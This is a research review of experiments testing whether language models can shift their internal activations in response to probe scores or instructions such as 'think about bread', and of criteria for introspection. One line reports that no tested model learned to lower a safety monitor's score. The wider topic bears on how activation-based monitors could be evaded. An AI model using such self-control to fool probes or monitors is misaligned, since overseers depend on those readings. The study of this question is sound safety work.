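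Aoki and colleagues argue for the planning account but don't test it. If it is correct, the shift should be largest at the start of the inserted sentence and shrink as each further word makes the planned reply less relevant. Averaging over the tokens hides this pattern. A plain request for a kind sentence, with no labelled examples, should also move the projection about as far as the labelled prompt does. If the labelled prompt moved it much further on the same inserted sentences, planning would not fully explain the shift.

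### One sentence and a score

Aoki and colleagues instead remove the labelled examples. They tell the model that they will score its replies by their own criteria, and that it should maximise the score while outputting only a given sentence. After each reply, the model sees only a number. The sentence stays the same for all 50 turns of a session.

The number comes from a logistic-regression classifier applied to the average activations over the sentence. If $p$ is the classifier's probability for label 1 (positive, acceptable or true, depending on the dataset), the three kinds of feedback are

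$$s_1 = \lfloor 100p \rfloor, \qquad s_0 = 100 - s_1, \qquad s_{\text{random}} \sim \text{Uniform}\{0, \dots, 100\}$$

For example, if $p = 0.634$, a model receives a score of 63 in the condition that rewards label 1 and 37 in the condition that rewards label 0. The random scores are a baseline.

The classifiers learned from activations recorded in the same kind of session, with 100 sentences each repeated over 50 turns under random scores. A sentence's activations on its fortieth repetition can differ a good deal from its activations in isolation, so a classifier trained on isolated sentences might give unreliable scores.

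The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B at five depths each. They took about 250 sentences for the models to repeat from each of three sources: film-review sentences rated for sentiment, ETHICS, and a set of true and false statements. For sentiment, they chose neutral sentences so that the score could move either way. After every turn, they also asked the model, outside the transcript, whether the sentence was positive or negative, acceptable or unacceptable, or true or false, depending on the source.

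They relied on the model to repeat the sentence, whereas Ji-An and colleagues inserted it. The model repeated it exactly in 93.7% of turns. In the remaining turns, the different wording could have changed the activations. Those turns probably don't explain much of the effect, because Qwen3-8B repeated its sentences most faithfully and also had the most significant results.

### What a model would have to do to succeed

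When a model repeats a neutral sentence and receives a score of 52, that score alone gives it very little information. To raise the score deliberately, the model needs its activations to differ between repetitions so that it can compare them. Because the sentence is the same each time, the differences have to come from the growing transcript. The model then has to relate those differences to the scores that followed and use that relationship to change how it processes the next repetition.

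This is awkward because information travels only upward through the layers. If the score depends on layer 16, the model must adjust at or below that layer, where it can't read the layer-16 activations that produced the earlier scores. It can use only the displayed numbers and whatever traces the lower layers contain.

Even so, one simple mechanism could raise the score without identifying what it measures. Suppose an attention head averages the stored states of $n$ earlier repetitions and gives more weight to those with better scores, so that repetition $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the weight $\frac{1}{n} + \beta(r_i - \bar r)$. If the score is a projection, $r_i = w \cdot h_i$, and the head passes the states on unchanged, the projection of the weighted average is

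$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n} + \beta(r_i - \bar r)\Big)\, r_i \;=\; \bar r + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so copying from the higher-scoring repetitions raises the projection for any direction $w$. For example, if five repetitions have scores of 48, 50, 52, 49 and 51, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.25, and the weighted average is 50.5 instead of 50. A model could instead lower the average to 49.5 by reversing the weights. The gain is small because repetitions of the same sentence hardly differ, and it disappears if the displayed scores are random.

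Nobody has shown that models do this, but it gives an idea of how large an effect we might expect from a model that uses its stored activations in a very basic way.

### Many significant results, small and inconsistent

Aoki and colleagues tested whether the classifier's output at the last turn was higher when feedback rewarded label 1 than when it rewarded label 0. They ran the same test on the model's own judgement of the sentence. With three datasets, four models, five layers and two measures, there were 120 tests, and 45 were significant in the expected direction after correction for multiple testing. The counts for each measure are as follows.

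| Dataset | Classifier output (20 tests) | Model's own judgement (20 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12 | 12 |
| Morality | 6 | 7 |
| Truth | 6 | 2 |

Chance doesn't explain 45 significant results, because the correction is meant to keep false positives to about 5% of them, or roughly two. The results were spread unevenly across models, with 19 from Qwen3-8B and only 6 from Qwen3-32B.

All the effects were below 0.5, measured by Cohen's $d$ or a similar measure for proportions. A small effect can still be highly significant here because each sentence is compared with itself under the two kinds of feedback. Suppose the classifier's outputs for 256 sentences correlate at 0.95 between the two kinds. The standard error of the difference, in units of $d$, is then $\sqrt{2 \times 0.05 / 256} \approx 0.02$, so even a $d$ of 0.05 would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

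The tests were one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means that the output moved opposite to the rewarded direction. At least 11 of the 60 tests on classifier output had p-values of 0.996 or more. Four of these came from Qwen3-32B on the morality data, where the classifier's output was lower when a high output earned a high score. The scores clearly affected the activations, but often in the direction that made the scores worse. In four settings, the model's judgement of the sentence moved in the rewarded direction while the classifier's output clearly moved in the opposite direction, so the two measures don't track a single underlying state.

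Some of the apparent successes can't be self-control in any interesting sense. Four of the 12 tests on classifier output at the first layer were significant, but attention heads in that layer read only the embeddings of earlier tokens, not anything the model computed from them at earlier turns. Any effect there has to come from the visible tokens, which differ between transcripts mainly in their digits.

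#### Drift, and a loop that could imitate control

On the sentiment data, the classifier's output at the middle layer rose over the session under all three kinds of feedback, including random scores. The share of sentences that the models labeled positive also rose. Without the other conditions, the rise under feedback that rewarded positivity would have looked like successful training.

This drift might also help explain why sentiment gave the most significant results. As the activations become more positive, a model rewarded for label 1 gets rising scores and a model rewarded for label 0 gets falling ones. A run of good scores may make a model's activations more positive, and bad scores may make them less positive. The two conditions would then move apart in the expected direction even if the model did not know, or try to find out, what the score measured. Scores have no such natural link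 to whether a statement is true, and the truth data gave the fewest significant results.

One could test this conjecture by showing models invented scores that steadily rise or fall regardless of the models' activations. If rising scores made the sentiment classifier's output rise too, the success on sentiment would need no further explanation. That result would also weaken the claim by Aoki and colleagues that success on their task is sufficient evidence of control through privileged access.

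Aoki and colleagues wrote in their ICML abstract that the models "do not demonstrate control" over privileged representations. In the full paper, they made the more careful claim that the models do not demonstrate "reliable control", which fits the 45 significant tests better.

### Ten models and 42 scores

Baldelli and colleagues also fixed the sentence, but inserted it at every turn, so the model generated no text. They tested the five models from their free-text experiment and five more: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-12B. Each session repeated one of 40 sentences for 30 turns, and the goal was to make one of the 42 readouts as high or as low as possible.

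They had named three ways a score could move as instructed. A writer could learn from the conversation which sentences work, a model could choose its sentences by consulting its own activations, or a model could change how it processes a sentence that is already there. When the text is inserted, the model doesn't choose the sentences, so only a change in processing could move the score.

After the researchers subtracted the sessions with random scores, Qwen3.5-27B's maximise and minimise sessions ended 1.8 points apart. The gap was 1.1 points in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 points in Gemma-4-31B, and the other seven models' gaps were within 0.2 points of zero. One standard deviation across ordinary sentences is about 21.5 points, so the largest gap, which includes movement in both directions, is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

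The shifts were far larger when the models could write freely, and Gemma-4-31B then moved its own scores more than twice as far as Qwen3.5-27B did. Gemma was better than Qwen at finding sentences that moved its scores but worse at changing its processing while the text stayed fixed, so skill at one seems to be a weak predictor of skill at the other.

The effects in the two Qwen models appeared within the first few turns and then persisted. Trial and error should instead produce steady improvement, and a handful of scores isn't enough to identify one direction among thousands. Copying from the better-scoring repetitions could start this early because it doesn't require identifying the direction. In both models, most of the movement was in readouts taken two thirds of the way through the network, while those at one third barely moved. That also fits an influence that attention builds up over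 many layers.

Gemma's 0.4-point effect is less convincing. It emerged only in the last turns, and at turn 30 it was visible only when the instructions described the readout. Baldelli and colleagues say they trust only effects that are large, sustained over the turns and still present after averaging. Gemma's effect is still present after averaging, but it is hardly large or sustained.

#### How far to trust a difference of one or two points

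With effects this small, the baseline matters a great deal. Random scores between 0 and 100 probably vary much more than the real scores of one repeated sentence. Comparing the two goals removes a model's reaction to that variation only if the reaction is the same under both, and Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that it differs when the model is trying to go up rather than down.

Human studies often use sham feedback, in which a control participant sees scores recorded from someone else. The closest equivalent would be to replay a session's own scores, but with fixed words and deterministic computation, the same scores would produce exactly the same activations. The researchers considered replaying scores from another sentence, which would have meant choosing the sentence arbitrarily. They also considered shuffling each session's own scores, but rejected this because of the computation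 required. Shuffling would be the best check, since it preserves the size and spread of the scores and breaks only their link to the activations.

The confidence intervals come from resampling the 40 sentences while keeping the same 42 readouts. They therefore indicate how well the result would hold for other sentences, but not for other readouts.

However, the loop between good scores and good mood is a weaker explanation here than in the experiment by Aoki and colleagues, because only two of the 42 readouts measure sentiment. A general reaction to success would raise some of the remaining readouts and lower others, and these changes should largely cancel out in the average.

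### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three experiments share the idea of fixed words and differ in almost everything else.

| | Ji-An and colleagues | Aoki and colleagues | Baldelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the sentence | Experimenters insert it | Model repeats it on instruction | Experimenters insert it |
| What the model learns from | Up to 256 labelled sentences | Scores for the repeated sentence | Scores for the repeated sentence |
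| Scored attempts | One, with no score shown | 50 | 30 |
| What is measured | Morality direction and principal components | Sentiment, morality and truth | 42 readouts, most without a clear meaning |
| Main comparison | Imitate label 1 or label 0 | Reward label 1 or label 0 | Maximise or minimise |
| Result | Clear effects, smaller than with free text | 45 of 120 tests significant, all effects below 0.5 | Three of ten models, up to 1.8 points |

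The labelled examples are probably the most important difference. They let a model infer from the text what kind of sentence it should imitate, which can then affect how it processes the inserted sentence. When only a score is available, the model can't do this, and the remaining effects are small. The first two experiments both included Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the contrast isn't due only to different models.

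The two studies that use scores disagree mostly about what to call their results. Aoki and colleagues found effects of up to 0.5 standard deviations but called them unreliable because they varied so much between settings. Baldelli and colleagues found an average effect of less than 0.1 and called it control because it held up across 42 readouts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the two groups divide by different spreads and an average over obscure readouts tends to be lower than the best result for a single probe. But the data don't conflict. Scores can shift the processing of a fixed sentence a little, and in a few models the shift goes slightly more often, or slightly further, in the instructed direction.

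Where the two studies tested the same models, their results agree. Qwen3-32B had the fewest significant tests in one study and no measurable effect in the other. The three models with an effect all belong to newer families than Qwen3, and the smaller models in those families, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, showed no effect. The ability may be stronger in newer and larger models, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. The largest model in any of these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and researchers outside the companies that develop the strongest models can't repeat the tests on them without access to their activations.

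Baldelli and colleagues also found that no model they tested learned to lower a safety monitor's score as instructed.

### Unable, or unable to find out how?

In Aoki and colleagues' sentiment data, the classifier's output rose over the session although the sentence stayed the same, so the output could change while the words were fixed. This answers the objection that fixing the words leaves a model nothing to control better than the two replies they give. They reply that, if the objection were right, that would itself be an answer to the question they were testing, and that people in decoded neurofeedback learn to change their brain activity while looking at an unchanging picture.

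Models can also change their activations while the text stays fixed when they know what to aim for. For example, Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 represents aquariums more strongly while writing an unrelated sentence if it is told to think about them. The hard part therefore seems to be working out from the scores what to change.

That search is hard for reasons unrelated to self-access. A session supplies at most 50 whole numbers, and an activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. The scores can also hide progress. A classifier's probability changes most when it is near one half and hardly at all near 0 or 1, as the derivative of the logistic function shows:

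$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad z = w \cdot h + b$$

If $z$ increases from 0 to 1, the displayed score rises from 50 to 73. If it increases from 4.7 to 5.7, the score stays at 99. This problem should be mildest for sentiment, because the researchers selected neutral sentences for it, and most of the significant results were also for sentiment. For sentences about which the morality or truth classifier was already confident, the score would have given a model much less information about changes in $z$.

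A person in a scanner can deliberately try something different, such as recalling a holiday. The models, however, couldn't write down a strategy, try it and then replace it, because Aoki and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models without their thinking mode and asked all four models for only the sentence. Any exploration had to come from how the transcript happened to alter a model's activations.

Telling models where the score comes from doesn't help either. Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt explaining that a trained probe would compute each score from the model's activations. Of the 120 tests, 38 were significant, against 45 before, and $d$ was at most 0.25. They conclude that hiding the rule didn't cause the poor performance. But the new prompt still didn't mention sentiment, morality or truth, which is the part of the rule a model could have acted on.

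Baldelli and colleagues also described the readout itself to the models, but this made no difference for the two Qwen models with the clearest effects. For most readouts, the description is of little practical use. Telling a model that its score depends on a fixed direction among principal components 200 to 1,000 gives it no indication of how to change the score. The average over all 42 readouts could therefore easily hide an improvement on the six with a familiar meaning.

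Failure at these tasks is therefore weak evidence of inability, and Aoki and colleagues say that it doesn't rule the ability out. It would help to measure how far the projection can move. Researchers could search for earlier turns that push the fixed sentence as far as possible along the probe direction, then report a model's effect as a fraction of that distance. An effect of 1.8 points would be 36% of the maximum if the best possible context moved the score by 5 points, but only 3.6% if it moved the score by 50.

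Longer training could also change the results. Ji-An and colleagues point out that neurofeedback experiments in neuroscience typically run for hours or days, long enough to produce lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The closest equivalent in a language model is updating its weights, which none of the three experiments did.

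## Raising or lowering a named concept on instruction

A model that has to raise a score must first find out what the score measures. Some experiments remove that step by naming the target. Researchers ask a model to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. The written words stay fixed, as in fixed-text control, but the prompt contains no labels or scores. Under these conditions, almost every model shifts its activations, often by a wide margin.

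### Aquariums in an unrelated sentence

Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about a certain word. A second version of the prompt used "Don't think about" instead.

To measure the effect, Lindsey needed a direction for each word. One prompt per word was enough, with no classifier and no labelled sentences. For "aquariums", the prompt was "Tell me about aquariums". Lindsey recorded the activations at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average of the same measurement for 100 other words:

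$$c = h_{\text{aquariums}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h_b$$

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves the concept vector, which reflects a state in which the model is about to talk about aquariums. Lindsey then computed the cosine between this vector and the activations at each token of the copied sentence, and compared it with the cosines for unrelated words.

About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, the cosine was clearly higher under "think" than under "don't think", especially on certain tokens. Under "don't think" it was still slightly higher than for unrelated words. The gap between the two instructions appeared in all the models tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, so the effect doesn't require an especially capable model. In some of them, including Opus 4.1, the concept's representation faded to baseline by the last layer and had almost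 no influence on the next word. Lindsey suggests that a capable model may predict the next word with such high confidence that the word's representation masks everything else.

The models also responded to incentives without a direct order. Opus 4.1 showed a very similar gap when the prompt said that it would be rewarded or punished for thinking about the word. The gap was much smaller or absent when Lindsey used prompts in which the word merely appeared in a phrase with positive or negative content, so a pleasant or unpleasant context is not enough to explain the result.

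Lindsey suggests that some attention heads probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and carry a trace of "aquariums" to every later token. An instruction or a promised reward could mark the word as worth attending to, so that these heads pick up more of it. Models would have learned this mechanism to talk about topics on request, and an instruction to "think about" a word would use it too. Lindsey says that such control may not require introspective awareness, unlike detecting a concept injected into the model's activations, which separate experiments tested.

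### Twenty-five models and six measures

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues turned this task into a benchmark in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested 25 open-weight models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters, on 50 neutral sentences and ten concrete concepts, including bread, denim and volcanoes. They kept a trial only if the model copied the sentence almost exactly.

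They changed the measurement in two ways. They added a baseline in which the model copies the sentence with no further instruction, so the concept never appears in the prompt. They also replaced the cosine with the projection onto the concept direction, which is the cosine multiplied by the length of the activation vector.

For most measures they report $d'$, which resembles Cohen's $d$ but divides by the standard deviation across sentences in the baseline alone.

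The table gives the range across the 25 models and the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score. All values are $d'$ except those for ordering by intensity, which are rank correlations.

| What the model has to do | Lowest | Highest | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the concept | 0.74 | 16.06 | 13.96 |
| Push it below the baseline | −0.35 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| Order it by requested intensity, from 1 to 4 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
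| Confine it to one part of the sentence | −0.22 | 6.77 | 4.82 |
| Raise it on every type of word | −0.54 | 4.03 | 3.42 |
| Confine it to one layer | −0.035 | 0.054 | 0.027 |

Values above 10 can't be compared fairly with the much smaller effects in the score-based experiments. Kowalski and colleagues chose sentences unrelated to the ten concepts, so the projection onto "bread" hardly varies without an instruction. A baseline that included recipes would vary more and give a smaller value for the same shift.

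For raising the concept, 23 models had values of 1.38 or higher, and the two GPT-OSS models had values below 1. The evidence that these two can raise the concept is weak, because Kowalski and colleagues report the layer where the effect is largest, so a model with no real effect would tend to score a little above zero.

#### Intensity, timing and layers

The researchers told the models to think about the concept "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 and checked whether the projections came out in the same order. A perfect order gives a rank correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels reduces it to 0.8. Eleven models averaged above 0.9. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a model could score 1 with four barely different projections. Wording also mattered a good deal. "Think intensely" raised the concept further than plain "think" in some models but lowered it in others, such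 as Mistral Small 3.1.

Models could also raise the concept more in one part of the sentence, most reliably the end. When told to think about it only after the fourth word, they raised it in roughly the right place but started too early or too late. They failed almost completely when told to think about it only on adjectives or only on punctuation, even though the concept was already strongest on punctuation and on words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the activations on such tokens can carry the concept more easily because copying a noun correctly constrains them more.

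No model could confine the concept to a layer named in the prompt. The architecture makes this difficult because anything layer 20 adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. To represent bread only at layer 20, a model would have to add it there and subtract it at layer 21. Ordinary training doesn't reward learning to do this, or linking the words "layer 20" to activity in that layer. Requests about intensity or the end of a sentence, by contrast, use ideas that are common in ordinary text.

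#### What "do not think" does

Under "do not think about bread", most models brought the projection back to about where it was without any mention of bread, but rarely lower. The low values overstate the failure, because a neutral sentence about a bus hardly activates the concept of bread, which leaves little to suppress. Six models had negative values. The measure uses the layer with the strongest suppression, so their average projection stayed above the baseline at every layer measured.

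In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the projection onto the concept direction returned to baseline under "do not think" because the activation vectors became shorter, while their cosine with that direction stayed above baseline. For example, a vector of length 100 with a cosine of 0.020 has a projection of 2, and so does a vector of length 80 with a cosine of 0.025, but the second points more toward bread. This may be why Lindsey, who used the cosine, still saw a trace of the forbidden word.

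#### Why a small, old model came first

Kowalski and colleagues combined the six measures into one score between 0 and 1. They rescaled each measure so that 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, took the geometric mean $G$, and reported $S = 2G - 1$. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.538, and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 0.059.

A score of 0.538 may sound mediocre, but it is close to the practical maximum. A model with full marks on four measures that could neither push a concept below the baseline nor confine it to a layer would get

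$$S = 2\,(0.5 \times 0.5)^{1/6} - 1 \approx 0.59$$

The scale also depends on which models were tested, because for three of the measures the researchers set "full control" just above the best result they found.

Size didn't predict the score. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post in which the researchers invited comments on their draft, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. The researchers think it unlikely that newer models have simply become worse at this, and suspect that the control now happens somewhere the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, a GPT-OSS model told to think about bread may have done so in the reasoning it writes before copying the sentence, but the researchers measured only the sentence.

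The researchers also followed two Olmo models through training. The score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 at the end of pretraining, and then stayed around 0.4. As far as the researchers know, nobody trained these models to control their activations. But early checkpoints are also worse at following any instruction, so they may score low because they can't interpret "think about bread while you write". The rise may have little to do with activations in particular.

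In another experiment, Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while thinking about a concept. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, but thinking about the concept didn't reduce the number of correct answers. Activation along the concept's direction stayed elevated on all but the hardest problems, where the result was uncertain. The researchers subtracted the average rise along 29 other concept directions, which makes this result more convincing than the main benchmark's. In that benchmark, a general disturbance that raised many concepts at once could have contributed to the effect.

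### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

Lindsey and Kowalski's group chose a concept and looked for it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method that lists concepts without being told what to look for. They call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to the activations at layer $l$ would, on average, change the last layer at the same token and at later ones:

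$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(\text{final})}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers a thousand ordinary texts. Multiplying the activations by $J_l$ and then applying the model's usual final step ranks every token in its vocabulary. The top tokens show which words the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange". Words such as "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, "nine" appeared at one depth and "seven" at a later one. In the last layers, the rest of "crookedly" appeared instead.

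In another task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the ranking included "forty", along with near misses such as 39 and 41. The counts were often wrong, and their accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the request. In Claude Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true length, depending on the phrasing.

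These results go further than raising "bread" because the model had to compute "forty". The instruction only told it to count, so no attention head could have copied the number from there. The instruction also determined whether the result took a form that the model could put into words. When the model instead continued a passage and had to break the line at the right place, it tracked the length without any number words appearing. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties along the lens directions didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number words did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

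#### The part that instructions can reach

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a model can report are also the ones it can change on request. They call these representations the J-space, the set of activations that a few lens directions can combine to form. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

To test reporting, they made concept vectors the same way Lindsey did and split each into a part inside the J-space, which carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then had the model think of something, such as a sport, and swapped it for another before the model named it. Swapping along the J-space part put the new word in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder.

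To test control, researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose by several standard deviations in the lens. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved, although real Python code moved it a lot. Imagined changes to tense, part of speech and capitalisation gave the same pattern. This is good evidence that the instruction added a thought about Python without changing how the model read the code. It is weaker evidence that the model can't change its activations outside the J-space on instruction, because re-encoding the JavaScript as Python would have meant misreading the text, which the model was not told to do.

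The split also makes the benchmark results harder to interpret. If open-weight models resemble Claude in this respect, most of a concept vector lies outside the part that supports reports. A higher projection onto the "bread" vector would then show that something related to bread has increased, but not that the model could report it.

#### A mention is almost enough

For fruit and arithmetic, Gurnee and colleagues also tried prompts that named the target without telling the model to do anything with it. The target then reached the top of the ranking almost as often as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. "Do not think about X" had about the same effect as just mentioning X. Calling X irrelevant to the task suppressed the target much better, though not perfectly.

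This may be compatible with the benchmark, even though "do not think" returned the concept to the baseline there. The two groups tested different models and used different measures. Gurnee and colleagues count a trial if the concept ranks first at any token and any layer, so one brief appearance is enough. Kowalski and colleagues average the projection over the whole sentence, so a brief appearance has little effect. Both results would follow if a forbidden concept appeared once and then faded.

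Still, the benchmark should include a prompt that mentions bread without an instruction to think about it. The baseline differs from "think about bread" in both the instruction and the word "bread", so part of the measured rise may come from the word alone. Comparing "think" with "do not think" avoids this problem because both prompts contain the word.

When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept, they also found words beginning with "fail" in the lens in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the model before it was trained as an assistant. They tentatively interpret this as a trace of the model registering its own failure. But suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with. The words may simply be associated with the instruction, since people who write about trying not to think of something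 usually go on to say that they failed.

### Control of activations, or a record of the task?

A commenter on the forum post objected that the benchmark may not measure control of activations. To follow any instruction, a model has to represent what it is supposed to do. Given "Think about bread at intensity 4", it might represent that the side topic is bread and the requested strength is 4. That representation includes the concept, so it would raise the projection onto "bread". Given "Don't think about bread", the model might represent bread as something to avoid, perhaps along a different direction from the one the researchers measure. The projection would then be low even though the model was still representing bread.

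The researchers replied that this is possible but broadly fits what they want to measure. A model might have one internal operation for thinking about bread and another for thinking hard about it, without being able to set an exact strength. The commenter answered that the results would then show only that different prompts produce different representations. The researchers didn't see a clear difference between that and control, as long as the model reliably distinguishes such instructions and its activations change accordingly.

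Both sides have a point, because "control" can mean just making a requested change, or also checking the result and correcting it. A pianist who plays softly on request controls the volume in the first sense, even if doing so only requires remembering the request. The pianist also controls it in the second sense, by hearing the result and adjusting if the piano is louder than expected. None of these experiments shows a model checking and correcting its activations in this way. A model could follow every instruction in the benchmark without any information about how strongly it is representing bread.

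Researchers could test whether the model responds to its own state by subtracting some of the bread direction halfway through the sentence and checking whether the model makes up for the loss on later tokens. Attention to the instruction would automatically restore part of what was removed, so partial recovery would not be enough evidence. The model would have to overshoot, or draw more on the instruction than it does without the subtraction.

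The concept vector comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about the concept, and an instruction to think about bread may prepare the model to talk about bread. This objection is similar to the planning account that Aoki and colleagues gave for fixed-text control. Lindsey raises the same problem for Ji-An and colleagues' experiments and concedes that it also applies to the "think about" task. Telling the model to write nothing else reduces the problem, but the model may still prepare something it never writes.

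### Why a name is easier to follow than a score

Baldelli and colleagues found that only three of ten models could change a score while the text stayed fixed, and those three changed it only slightly. This result is compatible with large effects on "bread" because the two tasks give a model very different material to work with.

The word "bread" in a prompt produces activations that already point along the bread direction, and attention can copy them. If a head adds a small multiple $\alpha$ of such a vector $v$ to every token of the sentence, the projection onto a unit direction $w$ changes by

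$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v) = \alpha\,\lVert v \rVert \cos(w, v)$$

When $w$ is the bread direction, the cosine is large and positive. When $w$ is a random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically around $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Thinking about bread, denim or volcanoes would then move the score very little, and possibly the wrong way. To move it much, a model would have to combine many concepts in the right proportions, with only a few dozen scores to guide it.

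The J-space results suggest a further obstacle. If instructions mainly affect representations that correspond to words, a direction unconnected to any word may be hard for a model to move even if the model has identified it. Most of Baldelli and colleagues' readouts were probably of this kind.

Skill at one task doesn't seem to carry over to the other. Of the six models tested in both the benchmark and the fixed-text experiment of Baldelli and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3.1-32B had the highest benchmark scores, 0.456 and 0.402, but neither measurably changed the scores of a fixed sentence. Qwen3.6-27B did, though its benchmark score was only 0.136. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and the benchmark score mixes several abilities. But the comparison does suggest that an inability to change their activations wasn't the reason these models failed with scores.

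Using the same direction in both tasks would be more conclusive. Researchers could compute a score from the bread direction, show a model only that score for 30 turns, and then reveal that it measures how much the model is thinking about bread. If the score stayed flat and jumped only after the model read the word "bread", the model's difficulty would have been in finding the target.

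## What a result must show to count as introspection

Even if a model correctly reported its activations, or changed them on request, people would still disagree about whether it had introspected. They disagree about introspection in humans too. Quanta Magazine reports that some philosophers and psychologists think it is closely related to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion. The definition matters because it affects what we conclude about a system. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that strong evidence of introspection would make it more likely that a system is conscious, and give us more reason to rely on what it tells us about itself.

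Researchers who test language models mostly leave consciousness aside. They argue about how a report must depend on the state it describes, and about whether the model must have information that an outsider lacks.

### Accurate reports with the right cause

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lenient definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the description. In the paper's example of introspection, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

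Reporting activation labels would probably pass this test. The model often gives the right label, and its activations along the morality direction plausibly help it recognise a kind act. To confirm the link, researchers would need to shift the activations along that direction, or intervene in some other way, and check whether the reported label changes. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did something similar when they injected the false answer.

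Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition is too broad. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but reading a thermometer isn't introspection. Song and colleagues also argue that asking the model is no better than using an external evaluator if anyone with the same text could reach the same answer by the same method.

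Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output. The model must also have a metacognitive representation, meaning that it registers the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. To illustrate the last condition, Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that make a model say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin with "I am thinking about", because that fits the question, and then add "love" without having recognised anything.

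Labels from the morality direction are somewhat accurate and probably grounded. They do worse on the internality condition. The example sentences appear in the assistant's turns, but the experimenters put them there, so a model that labels a sentence by its moral tone is doing what the condition is meant to exclude. The accuracy figures don't show whether the last condition, metacognitive representation, is met. Ji-An and colleagues treat whatever produces a correct report as second-order, which assumes a metacognitive representation instead of testing for one. Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated such representations directly either.

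### An advantage over outsiders

Binder and colleagues' experiment on self-prediction suggests a stricter criterion, that a model must outperform a second model that has learned from the first one's record. For activation labels, researchers would train a second model on many sentences with the first model's labels, then test which of the two labels new sentences better. In the closest existing experiment, Baldelli and colleagues had models write for each other and found no advantage for a model writing for itself.

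*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests a similar comparison, in which one model would learn to predict the responses of another that has been trained to report low-level signals in its activations. The paper states that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models not trained to report such signals.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of outsider. A weaker model may lose simply because it reads less well.

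Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Introspection need not be perfectly reliable.

In their temperature test, four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families had to judge whether a sentence was generated at a low temperature (0.5 or less) or a high one (1.5 or more). They were no more accurate on their own sentences than on one another's, and on both they did no better than guessing. This is fair evidence against the claim that these models know their temperature, but it demonstrates the criterion less well, because none of the models could do the task.

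#### What the cost criterion implies for activation labels

The criterion leads to a surprisingly definite answer for activation labels, once one decides whether a copy of the model's weights is "special knowledge".

A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. If a prompt contains 256 labelled sentences and each takes up 30 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B spends about

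$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (256 \times 30) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}$$

operations on the examples. An outsider with a copy of the weights can run the same text only as far as layer 16, if the labels come from there, for half the cost. The outsider then fits a linear classifier to the recorded activations. With 4,096 entries per sentence, a thousand rounds of fitting take about $4 \times 10^9$ operations, which is less than a ten-thousandth of what the outsider saved by stopping halfway.

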